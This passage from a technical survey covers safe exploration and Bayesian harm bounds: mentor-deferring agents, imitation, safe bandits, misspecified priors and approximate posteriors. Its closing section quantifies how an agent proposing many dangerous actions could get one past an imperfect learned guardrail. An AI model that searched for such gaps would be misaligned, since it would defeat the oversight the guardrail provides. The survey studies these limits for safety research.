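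The test environment for Mentee was a grid of 100 cells. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 in every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

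The paper acknowledges that only Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own, it relies on the posterior average and may destroy itself by generalising badly from what it has seen.

### Planning for the worst case

Cohen and Hutter address this weakness by making the agent pessimistic. Their hypotheses are world-models, which predict observations and rewards between 0 and 1. The agent also keeps a posterior over possible policies of the mentor. At each step it proceeds as follows:

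1. It forms the set described earlier, which contains the top-ranked world-models with a total posterior above β.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected discounted reward that any world-model in the set predicts. It selects the policy for which this lowest value is highest, and calls that value Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from the posteriors, and computes the value X that this mentor would achieve in this world.
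4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. It defers to the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y = 0. Otherwise it follows the selected policy.

For example, if X = 0.8 and Y = 0.5, the agent defers with probability 0.15. The exception for Y = 0 covers situations where every policy might lead to zero reward forever.

The main safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. Let E be any event that a program can detect in the agent's record within certain limits of time and memory, and suppose the set of world-models includes everything that programs can compute within matching limits. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E goes to zero. If E happens at all, the mentor probably chose the action that first caused it.

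The proof makes deliberate use of an alarmist hypothesis:

1. Take a copy of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. This doom copy is in the set of world-models and has some positive prior weight w.
2. As long as E has not happened, the copy and the truth predict the same observations, so the ratio of their posteriors stays constant.
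3. By the posterior floor of Proposition 4.2, the truth keeps at least a share δ of its prior weight at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ. The same then holds for the copy until E happens.
4. The models outside the agent's set hold less than 1 − β of the posterior. If 1 − β is no larger than δ · w, the copy therefore cannot drop out.
5. While the copy is in the set, any policy whose next action causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses a policy with a positive worst-case value if there is one, and otherwise defers.

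The probability of failure is therefore at most (1 − β)/w. If the doom copy has a prior of one in a million and the designer tolerates a failure probability of 0.05, β must be 0.99999995.

The proof does not assume that E is harmful, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent is just as unlikely to be the first to try a cure as the first to cause an explosion. The mentor can lift this restriction by making E happen, because if rewards continue afterwards, the observations refute the doom copy.

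This partly solves the problem of over-caution in a pessimistic agent. With probability 1, the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's policy, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up, and they know of none for any agent in environments this general.

The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5. For any β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. If a program can check within the same limits whether the mentor would ever take a given action, the probability that the agent takes an action the mentor never would goes to zero as β approaches 1. The agent improves on the mentor by choosing better among actions the mentor might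 take. The agent is an idealisation, since nobody could compute its posterior or policy with a large set of world-models.

### Imitating the mentor

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues study a learner that imitates a demonstrator and receives no rewards. Each hypothesis describes a policy the demonstrator might follow, which gives the probability of every action after every possible history. The demonstrator may act randomly and may change over time. The environment never restarts, whereas earlier theorems on imitation assumed that the learner could begin again after a failure.

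Like the program in the travel-agency simulation, the imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. The rest of the time, it asks the person it is imitating. For example, suppose a surgeon chooses procedure A with probability 0.7 under one plausible hypothesis and 0.5 under another, and otherwise chooses procedure B. The imitator chooses A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, and asks the surgeon with probability 0.2.

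This rule keeps rare accidents rare. While the true policy is in the plausible set, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never takes one on its own that the demonstrator would never take. When the imitator asks, which it does with probability θ, the demonstrator chooses the action. The total probability of any action is therefore at most 1 + θ times what it would be with the demonstrator in charge. If the values of θ always add up to at most 5 over a run, the probability of any accident rises by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148. An accident that had a one-in-a-billion chance with the demonstrator in charge would then have a chance of at most 1.5 in ten million.

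The comparison is valid only if an action has the same effect whoever takes it. It would fail, for instance, if a patient followed the surgeon's advice but ignored the same advice from a program.

The bound on queries concerns the sum of θ³ over all time. Its expected value is at most

|A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the true policy. The imitator asks when plausible hypotheses disagree, and the answer is then evidence against some of them. If the imitator saw the demonstrator act at every step, the squares of the disagreements would have a finite sum. But it gets an answer only with probability θ, which adds another factor of θ and turns the squares into cubes.

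Because the sum of cubes is finite, the expected number of queries in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the share of steps with a query shrinks to zero. The total number of queries can still grow without limit. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the expected number of queries would be about 200 after 10,000 steps and 2,000 after a million.

The bound is also extremely loose. For the travel-agency simulation, which had 17 possible actions, it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ queries under equal priors, while the program needed only about 487 per run. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

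Their general theorem on unlikely events has the same weakness. With two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.005 and 1,000 steps, it gives a bound below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about 10⁻⁶⁹⁰⁰⁰. The theorem shows that sufficiently rare events stay rare, but it gives no useful bound for accidents likely enough to worry about.

### Delegation with a finite list of hypotheses

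Kosoy obtains explicit rates for an agent that pursues rewards, but under stronger assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, and the next state depends only on the present state and action. There are N equally probable hypotheses, each describing both the environment and an advisor. The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it takes an optimal action with at least some small probability.

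The algorithm draws a hypothesis from the posterior, as Thompson sampling does, and follows that hypothesis's best policy for a number of rounds. In each round it takes the policy's action only if the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise it delegates the choice to the advisor. Since the advisor never enters a trap, the actions the algorithm takes itself are safe as long as the true hypothesis remains. The algorithm discards hypotheses whose posterior probability falls below a cut-off η, and by the posterior floor it discards the true one with probability at most ηN.

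H is the planning horizon, roughly the number of future rounds that matter to the agent. Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than H^(3/4) and that, with high probability, the number of delegations grows in proportion to H^(1/4). Making the horizon 16 times longer doubles the number of delegations and multiplies the regret bound by 8, so the bound on average regret per round halves. Unlike asymptotic optimality, regret includes the full loss from falling into a trap.

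The algorithm has to know the horizon in advance. The bound on regret also grows quickly with the number of hypotheses, N. Even ignoring an unspecified constant, with 1,000 hypotheses the horizon must exceed 10¹⁸ rounds before the bound falls below the worst possible loss.

### Starting from a known safe action

Some bandit algorithms replace the mentor with one action that the designer already knows to be safe. They need an assumption that connects this action to the others, or one that limits the harm from a single bad choice.

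Conservative bandit algorithms take the second route. They assume a baseline arm with a known average reward, and they keep the total expected reward to at least a fixed share of what the baseline alone would have earned. Suppose the baseline earns an average of 0.5 per round, rewards are never negative and the required share is 90 per cent. Nine rounds of the baseline earn an expected 4.5, which is 90 per cent of what ten rounds would earn. The algorithm can then try an unknown arm in the tenth round, even if that arm earns nothing. This protects a company's revenue during an experiment, but it isn't an acceptable safeguard when trying an arm could be fatal, because earlier rewards can't make up for a death.

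SafeOpt, an algorithm for optimising an unknown function under a safety limit, assumes that similar actions have similar effects. For example, a doctor may know that a drug's probability of harm is at most 0.04 at 10 mg and changes by at most 0.02 per milligram. The probability at 13 mg is then at most 0.1, so the doctor can try that dose if the limit is 0.1. If the data there show a probability of at most 0.06, the doctor can try doses up to 15 mg. The algorithm never reaches safe doses that lie beyond a dangerous range, but with high probability it keeps every dose tried within the limit and finds a nearly optimal dose among those it can reach in such steps.

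The method works better with a measurable warning sign, such as blood pressure, than with harm itself. Estimating a harm probability of 0.06 to within 0.02, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 540 patients, of whom about 32 would be harmed.

Safe versions of Thompson sampling for linear bandits assume that risk is a weighted sum of an action's known features, with unknown weights. Measuring the risk of a small change therefore also gives information about large ones. Suppose risk is the amount of an additive times an unknown rate between 0 and 1, and the limit is 0.2. At first, only amounts up to 0.2 are certain to be safe. If measurements show that the rate is at most 0.4, amounts up to 0.5 are also safe. These algorithms draw a hypothesis from the posterior and choose the best action among those that are safe under all plausible weights. With high probability, they stay within the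 limit in every round, and their regret over T rounds still grows roughly in proportion to √T.

Smoothness and linearity both work by excluding alarmist hypotheses in advance. The smoothness assumption rules out any hypothesis in which 13 mg is deadly while 10 mg is nearly harmless. If the drug has such a sharp threshold, the doctor's guarantee no longer holds.

### Trusting the mentor

None of the theorems about mentors guarantee that the mentor's own actions are safe. With Cohen and Hutter's agent, the mentor may still cause a catastrophe. Kosoy's guarantee requires an advisor that never enters a trap, and an imitator can repeat a demonstrator's mistakes. Using a mentor may therefore seem only to move the safety problem from the agent to the mentor.

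In the paper on Mentee, Cohen and colleagues accept that handing exploration to a mentor is pointless unless someone trusts the mentor. An agent that flies a plane needs a pilot as its mentor, and one that operates on patients needs a surgeon. They argue that this requires less than it seems to, because a mentor who only acts has to avoid carrying out dangerous plans but doesn't have to recognise them, as a supervisor would. People may fail to see that a long and unfamiliar sequence of actions ends in disaster, yet never happen to take those actions themselves. If the mentor can recognise the danger, Cohen and colleagues prefer to let the mentor block individual actions, because this interferes less with what the agent does well.

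Cohen and Hutter make the same argument, and their theorem on unprecedented events supports it. The designers don't have to describe the catastrophe, and the mentor doesn't have to recognise it.

The reply works best for disasters that require an elaborate plan, and less well for simple slips, such as a tired surgeon cutting an artery. If a mentor makes a fatal slip once in 100,000 actions, 500 deferrals carry a total risk of about 0.5 per cent, but a million would almost certainly end in disaster. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero, but this does not by itself limit the total number of deferrals.

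When the agent defers also matters. A pilot who flies safely from take-off to landing may not be safe when a program hands over the controls midway through an unfamiliar manoeuvre. Kosoy's condition on the advisor covers this case because it applies in every state, including states that only the agent would bring about. However, few human advisors could meet that condition.

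## When no hypothesis in the set is true

A gambler assigns a prior of one half to each of two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with probability 0.6 and that it lands heads with probability 0.4. The coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 hypothesis by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the log odds follow a random walk with no drift.

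The odds depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, and the standard deviation of this difference is the square root of the number of tosses. After 100 tosses, a typical difference is 10, which gives odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, in favour of one false hypothesis. After 10,000 tosses, a typical difference is 100, and the odds are about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. The probability that one of the hypotheses has a posterior above 0.99 rises from 0.27 after 100 tosses to 0.91 after 10,000, although the gambler becomes no more accurate.

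The favoured hypothesis also keeps changing. In the appendix that gives this example, Bengio and colleagues show that each posterior comes arbitrarily close to both 1 and 0 infinitely often. The tosses are i.i.d., although the main text cites the example as proof that convergence requires i.i.d. data. The example instead violates the appendix's condition that the true hypothesis must have positive prior weight. The shrinking doses and the one-off allergy test are better examples of what can go wrong without i.i.d. data.

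If heads does harm, the true harm probability is 0.5, and none of the following rules estimates it reliably. When tails are ahead, MAP gives 0.4 and the posterior average is below 0.5, although an equal mixture of the two hypotheses would give 0.5. The plausible-set rule with α = 0.01 keeps both hypotheses, and so gives 0.6, only while the odds between them are below 99 to 1. After 10,000 tosses, there is a 0.46 probability that it keeps only the 0.4 hypothesis. A lower α delays this failure but doesn't prevent it, because the posterior probability of either hypothesis can get arbitrarily close to zero.

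### The nearest hypothesis

With i.i.d. data and finitely many hypotheses, the posterior favours the hypotheses nearest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Write P for the true distribution, which is now outside the set. The average change in the log odds of h against a rival h′ after one observation is

KL(P, h′) − KL(P, h)

so the nearer hypothesis gains on the other one. If the gambler replaced the 0.4 hypothesis with 0.45, its divergence from the fair coin would be about 0.005 instead of 0.020, and its posterior would converge to 1. In the original example the two divergences are equal, so neither hypothesis has an advantage.

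Robert Berk proved a general version of this result in 1966. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) notes that Berk's theorem places rather strong restrictions on the hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar fallback for their own i.i.d. theorem, in which the set of nearest hypotheses replaces the true one. The gambler's posterior satisfies this version trivially, since both hypotheses are in the nearest set and their posteriors always sum to 1.

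For dependent data, Shalizi replaces the divergence with a divergence rate, which is the long-run average, per observation, of the expected log ratio between the true probability of the data and their probability under the hypothesis. He assumes that the actual log ratio per observation converges to this rate with probability 1. Under further conditions on the prior, the posterior probability of any group of hypotheses goes to zero if the lowest rate in the group is higher than the lowest rate overall.

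He applies the theorem to a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. After a complete block, the next digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but after an odd number of 1s it is always 1. The hypotheses are Markov chains in which the next digit depends only on the last k digits, for every finite k. All of them are wrong, because the last k digits don't show whether a run of 1s longer than k has odd or even length. But such long runs are rare if k is large, so the divergence rates come arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. The posterior probability of each fixed k therefore goes to zero as the posterior shifts to larger k.

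Even so, the predictions become correct. Shalizi proves that the squared Hellinger distance between the posterior average's prediction of the next observation and the true distribution is eventually at most the best divergence rate, which is zero here. A decision maker can therefore predict well even when every hypothesis in the set is false, provided some are nearly right.

The conditions on the prior matter more when no hypothesis in the set is true. Suppose the set includes, for every possible record, the hypothesis that this record will repeat forever. One of these hypotheses always fits the data so far perfectly, but the next few observations will probably refute it, and another will then fit perfectly. The prior must give such hypotheses so little weight that they never dominate the posterior. How small that weight must be depends on the process that generates the data, and Shalizi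 says his techniques can't guarantee convergence by restricting the prior alone.

### An ordinary regression that goes wrong

The posterior can also fail to concentrate on the hypothesis nearest the truth, even when that hypothesis is simple, has plenty of prior weight and predicts well. Grünwald and van Ommen show this for regression, the standard method for predicting one quantity from others, in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014).

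In the simplest example, each data point depends on a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is noise around zero. If it lands tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The hypotheses are polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, and each assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere, which is false because half the points have no noise. The nearest hypothesis is the flat line y = 0. It gives the correct average of y at every x, and its noise level matches the average size of its errors.

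With 100 data points, the posterior still favors wiggly curves that predict badly. The points at zero cause this, even though they lie exactly on the correct line. If the noise really is equally strong everywhere, the same method works very well.

The main experiment used 50 or 100 possible explanatory variables, only four of which mattered. When half the points were of the easy kind, ordinary Bayesian inference chose too many variables, made large errors and underestimated those errors. It recovered only with very large samples, and needed larger ones with 100 variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen expect that with infinitely many variables it would never recover, but they haven't proved this. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved such a failure for a more artificial classification problem.

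This happens because an average of hypotheses can behave differently from each of them. Curves that agree near zero but disagree elsewhere produce an average with little uncertainty near zero and more elsewhere, which resembles the real noise better than any single hypothesis does. The posterior puts weight on these curves because their average gives the data high probability, even though that average predicts y less well. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that it is still unknown whether real data often cause this problem.

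### Nearest in prediction but wrong about harm

Even if the posterior concentrates on the nearest hypothesis, that hypothesis may predict harm poorly. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that the nearest hypothesis is often of no interest in itself and is best only for certain tasks. These tasks include minimising squared error in linear regression, but generally not bounding the probability of harm.

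Suppose a drug trial records two independent outcomes for each patient: pain relief, which has a true probability of 0.5, and a heart attack, which has a true probability of 0.001. Hypothesis A is right about pain relief but gives heart attacks a probability of 0.0001. Hypothesis B is right about heart attacks but gives pain relief a probability of 0.6. A's divergence from the truth is about 0.0014 and B's is about 0.0204, so A is much nearer the truth, although it understates the probability of a heart attack by a factor of ten.

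With even prior odds, the expected log odds after 1,000 patients correspond to about 180 million to 1 in favour of A. MAP, the posterior average and the product rule all give an estimate of about 0.0001. The plausible-set rule does too, unless α is below about 0.000000006. An error about a rare event adds little to the divergence, however serious the event is. If the trial didn't record heart attacks, the error would add nothing.

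When no hypothesis in the set is true, the odds between hypotheses can also be a less reliable guide to an untried action. If the true hypothesis is in the set, then with probability at least 1 − δ, evidence about a standard drug never pushes that hypothesis's posterior below the floor. Otherwise, a hypothesis that correctly predicts that a new drug is harmful can drop out of the plausible set because it predicts the standard drug's results slightly less accurately than other hypotheses do.

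### Actions that confirm a wrong hypothesis

When the decision maker's actions determine the data, the nearest hypothesis depends on those actions. Suppose a clinic chooses between a low and a high dose and has two hypotheses about the illness, neither of them true. The table gives the probability that a patient recovers.

| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mild-illness hypothesis | 0.6 | 0.5 |
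| Severe-illness hypothesis | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.65 |

If the clinic gives the low dose, half the patients recover. This rate is closer to the 0.6 predicted by the mild-illness hypothesis than to the 0.3 predicted by the severe-illness hypothesis (the divergences are 0.020 and 0.087), so the posterior probability of the mild-illness hypothesis rises. The low dose is the better choice under that hypothesis, so the clinic keeps giving it and loses 15 recoveries per 100 patients compared with the high dose. If the clinic starts with the high dose, the recovery rate of 0.65 favours the severe-illness hypothesis, under which the high dose is the better choice. A clinic that maximises the expected recovery rate starts with the low dose if its prior for the mild-illness hypothesis is above 0.8.

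Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo named such a situation a Berk-Nash equilibrium in 2016. The decision maker takes the best action given their beliefs, and believes only hypotheses that are nearest to the truth for the data that this action produces. A decoy, by contrast, must exactly predict the results of the action that would be best if it were true. The mild-illness hypothesis predicts 60 recoveries per 100 patients and the clinic sees about 50, so it is not a decoy, but the only alternative in the set fits even worse.

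Esponda and Pouzo showed that, under certain conditions, if behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. In 2021 Drew Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack proved a result in the other direction. If an action is the only best choice under every hypothesis nearest to the truth for that action, then for some initial beliefs the decision maker settles on it with probability as close to 1 as we like. Both doses in the table meet this condition.

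The choice of action may never converge. Suppose the true recovery rates were 0.35 for the low dose and 0.5 for the high dose. Low-dose data would favour the severe-illness hypothesis, under which the high dose is better, and high-dose data would favour the mild-illness hypothesis, under which the low dose is better, so the clinic would switch between the doses forever. Yaw Nyarko published an example of such cycles in 1991.

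Thompson sampling doesn't reliably solve this problem. Its success depended on the posterior floor, which ensured that the decision maker tried the best arm infinitely often. In the table's example, low-dose data make the posterior of the severe-illness hypothesis shrink exponentially, so the clinic may draw that hypothesis only a few more times, or never again.

### Giving the data less weight

One remedy is to slow down learning. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate:

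tempered posterior of h ∝ P(h) · P(D | h)^η

At η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. In the fair coin example, η = 0.1 reduces the typical odds after 10,000 tosses from 4 × 10¹⁷ to about 58, the same as after 100 tosses without tempering. With α = 0.01, the plausible set would then typically contain both hypotheses and give an estimate of 0.6, which is high enough. But with any fixed η above zero, the odds still eventually become extreme.

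SafeBayes, an algorithm by Grünwald, chooses η from the data:

1. Take a list of learning rates. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25 of them, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the observations in order and compute the tempered posterior before each one.
3. Compute the average log loss of a hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gives to the next observation.
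4. Add up the losses and choose the rate with the smallest total.

The third step scores each hypothesis separately, whereas ordinary Bayesian practice would score the average prediction of all the hypotheses. Separate scoring removes the reward for combining bad hypotheses into a good average, and that reward caused the trouble in the regression example. SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 in that example and predicted well. In the main experiment, it did far better than ordinary inference when all the hypotheses were wrong and only slightly worse when one was right.

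The algorithm's guarantee covers i.i.d. data. Grünwald proved in 2012 that the posterior averaged over all stages of learning concentrates on the nearest hypotheses, if the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses near them and the probabilities that any two hypotheses give to the same outcome differ by at most a fixed factor. This doesn't help the gambler with the fair coin. The two hypotheses have the same expected log loss on every toss, so every learning rate has the same expected total loss and nothing leads the algorithm to choose a low one. It also doesn't help with the heart attacks, because hypothesis A is the nearest.

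Tempering still preserves the harm bound if the truth is in the set. The inverse of the truth's tempered posterior is a weighted sum of likelihood ratios, each raised to the power η. Under the truth, no likelihood ratio rises in expectation. Because x^η is a concave function of x, no ratio's power does either, so the sum is again a supermartingale. Ville's inequality then gives the same floor, δ times the prior, for any fixed η. A decision maker who picks one of 25 values of η after seeing the data can use δ/25 for each, which keeps the total probability of failure at most δ.

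*From Robust Tests to Bayes-Like Posterior Distributions* (Baraud, 2022) changes the posterior more radically. The ordinary likelihood is a product, so a single factor of zero makes the whole product zero. If a hypothesis says that a certain machine never fails, one false entry in the fault log permanently eliminates that hypothesis. Baraud replaces the log likelihood with statistics from robust tests, which limit the influence of any one observation. With high probability, the resulting posterior concentrates near the true distribution if the prior puts enough weight around some distribution close to the truth. The observations must be independent, but they may have somewhat different distributions.

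Baraud's result can use total variation distance to measure how close a hypothesis is to the truth. This is useful for safety because the distance bounds the error in the probability of every event. If a single observation shows whether harm occurred, a hypothesis within 0.02 of the truth underestimates the probability of harm by at most 0.02, and a guardrail can add that margin to its estimate. However, Baraud describes the constants in his theorems as a bit large, and the result does not cover dependent data, unrecorded harm or untried actions.

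### Bounds that loosen under a bad prior

*The E-Posterior* (Grünwald, 2023) addresses a different weakness, a prior that gives the truth too little weight. The method uses an e-variable Sₕ for each hypothesis h, which is a non-negative function of the data with expected value at most 1 under h. The e-posterior of h is 1/Sₕ. One possible e-variable is the ratio of prior to posterior, which makes the e-posterior equal to the posterior divided by the prior.

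To judge an action, the decision maker multiplies each hypothesis's harm probability by its e-posterior and takes the largest product, R. By Grünwald's theorem, the expected value of f(h*)/R under the truth is at most 1, where f(h*) is the true harm probability. This holds because R is at least f(h*) divided by the e-variable of h*, so f(h*)/R is at most that e-variable, whose expected value is at most 1.

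In the allergy example, the drug's harm probability is 0.8 for sensitive patients and 0.01 for others. A clear test lowers the probability of sensitivity from 0.1 to about 0.0055, which gives an e-posterior of about 0.055 and an R of about 0.044. For a sensitive patient, whose true harm probability is 0.8, this R is too low by a factor of 18. After a positive test, the e-posterior is 10 and R is 8, which is ten times too high. Since 5 per cent of sensitive patients get a clear test, their expected ratio of true harm probability to R is 0.05 × 18.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 1.

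Suppose the doctor mistakenly gives sensitivity a prior of 0.001. After a clear test, R is still about 0.040, while the posterior average drops from 0.0144 to 0.0100. After a positive test, R is 800, a true but useless bound. Grünwald writes that the bounds "get loose rather than wrong". However, the guarantee limits only the average ratio. For a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, the doctor must divide R by δ. With the original prior, this gives 0.88 after a clear test.

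The e-posterior also protects a decision maker who doesn't control the timing or the stakes. Suppose a statistician estimates the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, using a uniform prior. After n observations, the posterior expected squared error is 1/n. If the stakes grow in proportion to n, the expected loss is always 1. But somebody who knows the true mean can wait until the actual loss is 100, which is certain to happen eventually. Grünwald uses this example to show that the actual loss can exceed the loss a Bayesian expects by any amount, whereas his bound remains valid if its e-variables allow for stopping at any time.

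None of this helps if the truth is missing from the set. Grünwald says explicitly that he assumes the model to be correct.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

A decision maker can also weaken the assumption by using less specific hypotheses. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The environment may follow any distribution in the set, and the distribution may change adversarially from round to round. The agent judges a policy by the lowest expected reward possible under the hypothesis.

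For example, one hypothesis might be that the probability of heads on each toss lies between 0.45 and 0.55. This is true of the fair coin and of any coin whose bias drifts within that range. If heads does harm, the worst-case probability of harm on each toss is 0.55. The agent still needs one of its hypotheses to be true, but a hypothesis that leaves most of the world unspecified is much easier to get right than a complete model.

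In 2024 Kosoy applied the idea to bandits in which each arm has an unknown set of possible outcome distributions. The proposed algorithm's loss is measured against the reward the agent could have guaranteed by knowing the right set, which may be much less than the best possible reward. For certain classes of hypotheses that resemble linear bandits, the average loss per round shrinks to zero. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended the regret bounds to a wider range of problems, including some with states that change over time, but they did not address how much computation this would take. As with other regret bounds, a low average loss doesn't rule out a disaster while the agent is learning.

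### Checking whether the truth is in the set

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the work of Bengio and colleagues, argues that the realizability assumption merely restates the safety problem. To rely on the harm bound, someone must verify that the set contains a hypothesis that models the world correctly wherever harm is concerned. For a system that acts in many domains, this means verifying that its model of the world is adequate, and anyone who could do that would hardly need the bound. The commentary adds that there is "no graceful degradation" if the assumption fails. It accepts the theorems and describes its argument as a statement of what is still missing, not a refutation.

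Nobody can confirm from data that the set contains the true hypothesis, but the harm bound doesn't require this. The proof works if the set contains a hypothesis h′ that has enough prior weight, gives the observations their true probabilities, and never understates the probability of harm. The lower bound on the posterior then applies to h′, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. A designer can therefore overestimate harm without invalidating the bound.

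The guarantee also weakens gradually as the errors in h′ grow, but even small errors compound quickly over many observations. Suppose h′ understates the probability of each observation by a factor of at most 1.01. Any event in the first 100 observations is then at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as probable in reality as under h′. If h′ would leave the plausible set with probability at most 0.01 under its own predictions, the true probability that it leaves within 100 observations is at most 0.027. Over 1,000 observations the factor is about 21,000, so keeping the probability of failure below 0.05 would require a δ of about 0.000002 and a correspondingly low α.

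Data can also reveal that realizability has failed. In the fair coin example, a second gambler could bet against each of the two hypotheses, using a uniform prior over all possible biases, as in the construction of confidence sequences. If heads and tails come up equally often, both bets reach 20 times the initial stake, the level for dropping a hypothesis at δ = 0.05, after about 275 tosses. The first gambler would then know that something was wrong and could stop relying on the posterior. Such a test can detect only errors about what has been observed, not errors about unrecorded harm or actions that nobody has tried.

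Another reply is to use a broader prior. If the first gambler adds the fair coin with a prior of only 0.001, the fair coin's expected log odds overtake each rival's after about 300 tosses. At the extreme, a universal prior like AIXI's covers every computable hypothesis, but the cut-off α must then be very low. If the shortest description of the truth takes 1,000 bits, α must be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³ for δ = 0.05. A plausible set that large will contain hypotheses that overstate the danger of almost any action, and nobody can compute it.

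A third possibility, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem, is to derive bounds from partial explanations. People do something similar when they imagine what could go wrong without modelling everything else. Such bounds might remove the need for a single hypothesis that is right about the whole world, but Bengio and colleagues do not derive any.

E-variables can be used to test a claim without a complete hypothesis about patients, doctors or the illness. For example, a clinic might test the claim that a treatment's harm probability is at most 0.1 for every patient, whatever has happened before. A gambler betting against the claim starts with one unit of money, which is multiplied by 2.8 after each patient who is harmed and by 0.8 after each one who isn't. If the claim is true, the expected factor is at most 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance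 of ever reaching 20 units. If the first three patients were harmed, the gambler would have about 22 units and the clinic would reject the claim. However, the clinic learns nothing from this test until patients are harmed.

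## Errors in the computed posterior and search for its weak points

All the bounds so far assume an exact posterior, but a decision maker can usually only approximate it. Some errors in the approximation weaken the guarantee only slightly, while others remove it altogether.

### Errors in proportion to the weights

Suppose the computed weight of every hypothesis is within a factor 1 ± ε of its exact posterior, for some ε below 1. The plausible-set bound then survives if the decision maker multiplies the cut-off α by (1 − ε)/(1 + ε):

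1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the exact posterior of the truth never falls below δ · P(h*), so its computed weight never falls below (1 − ε) · δ · P(h*).
2. The exact posteriors of any group of hypotheses add up to at most 1, so the computed running total never exceeds 1 + ε. This is true even if the errors have changed the ranking.
3. The truth's share of the running total is therefore at least (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) · δ · P(h*), and the truth stays in the set if α is below this number.

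In the allergy example, where sensitivity has a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.005 if the weights are exact. If the weights can be wrong by 10 per cent, α must be below about 0.0041, and if they can be wrong by 50 per cent, below about 0.0017. These limits hold even if the errors differ from one hypothesis to the next. Lowering α makes the set larger and the guardrail more cautious.

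However, errors in the likelihood compound over many observations. If a program computes each factor with an error of up to 0.01 per cent, α must be about 7.4 times lower after 10,000 observations. Errors in the harm probabilities directly affect the estimate, so the guardrail must add a margin for them.

### Hypotheses that a sample misses

A common way to approximate a posterior is to draw hypotheses from it at random and count how often each comes up. Suppose that after a large trial, the hypothesis that a drug is harmless has a posterior probability of 0.999. A rival hypothesis, under which the drug harms the patient with probability 0.8, has a posterior probability of 0.001. The probability that 1,000 independent draws never include the rival hypothesis is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

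With α = 0.0005, the exact plausible set contains both hypotheses and gives an estimate of 0.8. If the sample misses the rival, the rival's computed weight is zero, which corresponds to ε = 1. The estimate is then zero, and no positive α can put the rival in the plausible set. The sample does not reveal this error, because a drug with no such danger would also produce 1,000 draws of the harmless hypothesis.

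About 3,000 draws would include the rival with probability 0.95. But if the decision maker allows for a truth that takes 20 bits to describe, as in the earlier example, its posterior probability may fall to about 0.00000005, and finding it with probability 0.95 would take about 63 million draws.

Searching directly for dangerous hypotheses is more efficient. In the drug example, suppose the harmless hypothesis gives harm a probability of 0.0001. A program that draws hypotheses in proportion to posterior times harm probability would pick the rival 89 per cent of the time. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest a related method, sampling at a low "temperature" so that the draws concentrate on the hypotheses with the highest scores. If the program finds a dangerous hypothesis, it can compute prior times likelihood for it and check whether it belongs in the set. Missing other hypotheses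 can't make the program wrongly reject this one, because leaving them out only lowers the running total and raises this hypothesis's share of it. But the program still has to find the dangerous hypothesis before it can check it.

Obtaining a reliable posterior, or Bayesian oracle, is probably the hard part, as Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the 2024 paper, agreed. The paper proposes amortised inference, in which developers train a neural network to estimate posterior probabilities. Training takes a lot of computation once but makes each later estimate fast. Bengio and colleagues think this is feasible because others have already used such networks to infer causal structures and to sample from difficult posteriors in language models. Amortised inference addresses speed but doesn't limit the network's relative error on improbable hypotheses, and the paper lists correcting dangerous errors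 in a learned estimator as a separate open problem.

### An agent that looks for mistakes

The exact plausible-set bound holds for all actions at once, so while the true hypothesis is in the set, an agent cannot find an action whose danger the guardrail understates, however long it searches. A learned estimator does not give this guarantee. If it wrongly clears 1 per cent of dangerous actions, independently of each other, an agent that proposes 1,000 dangerous actions will get at least one past the guardrail with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99996.

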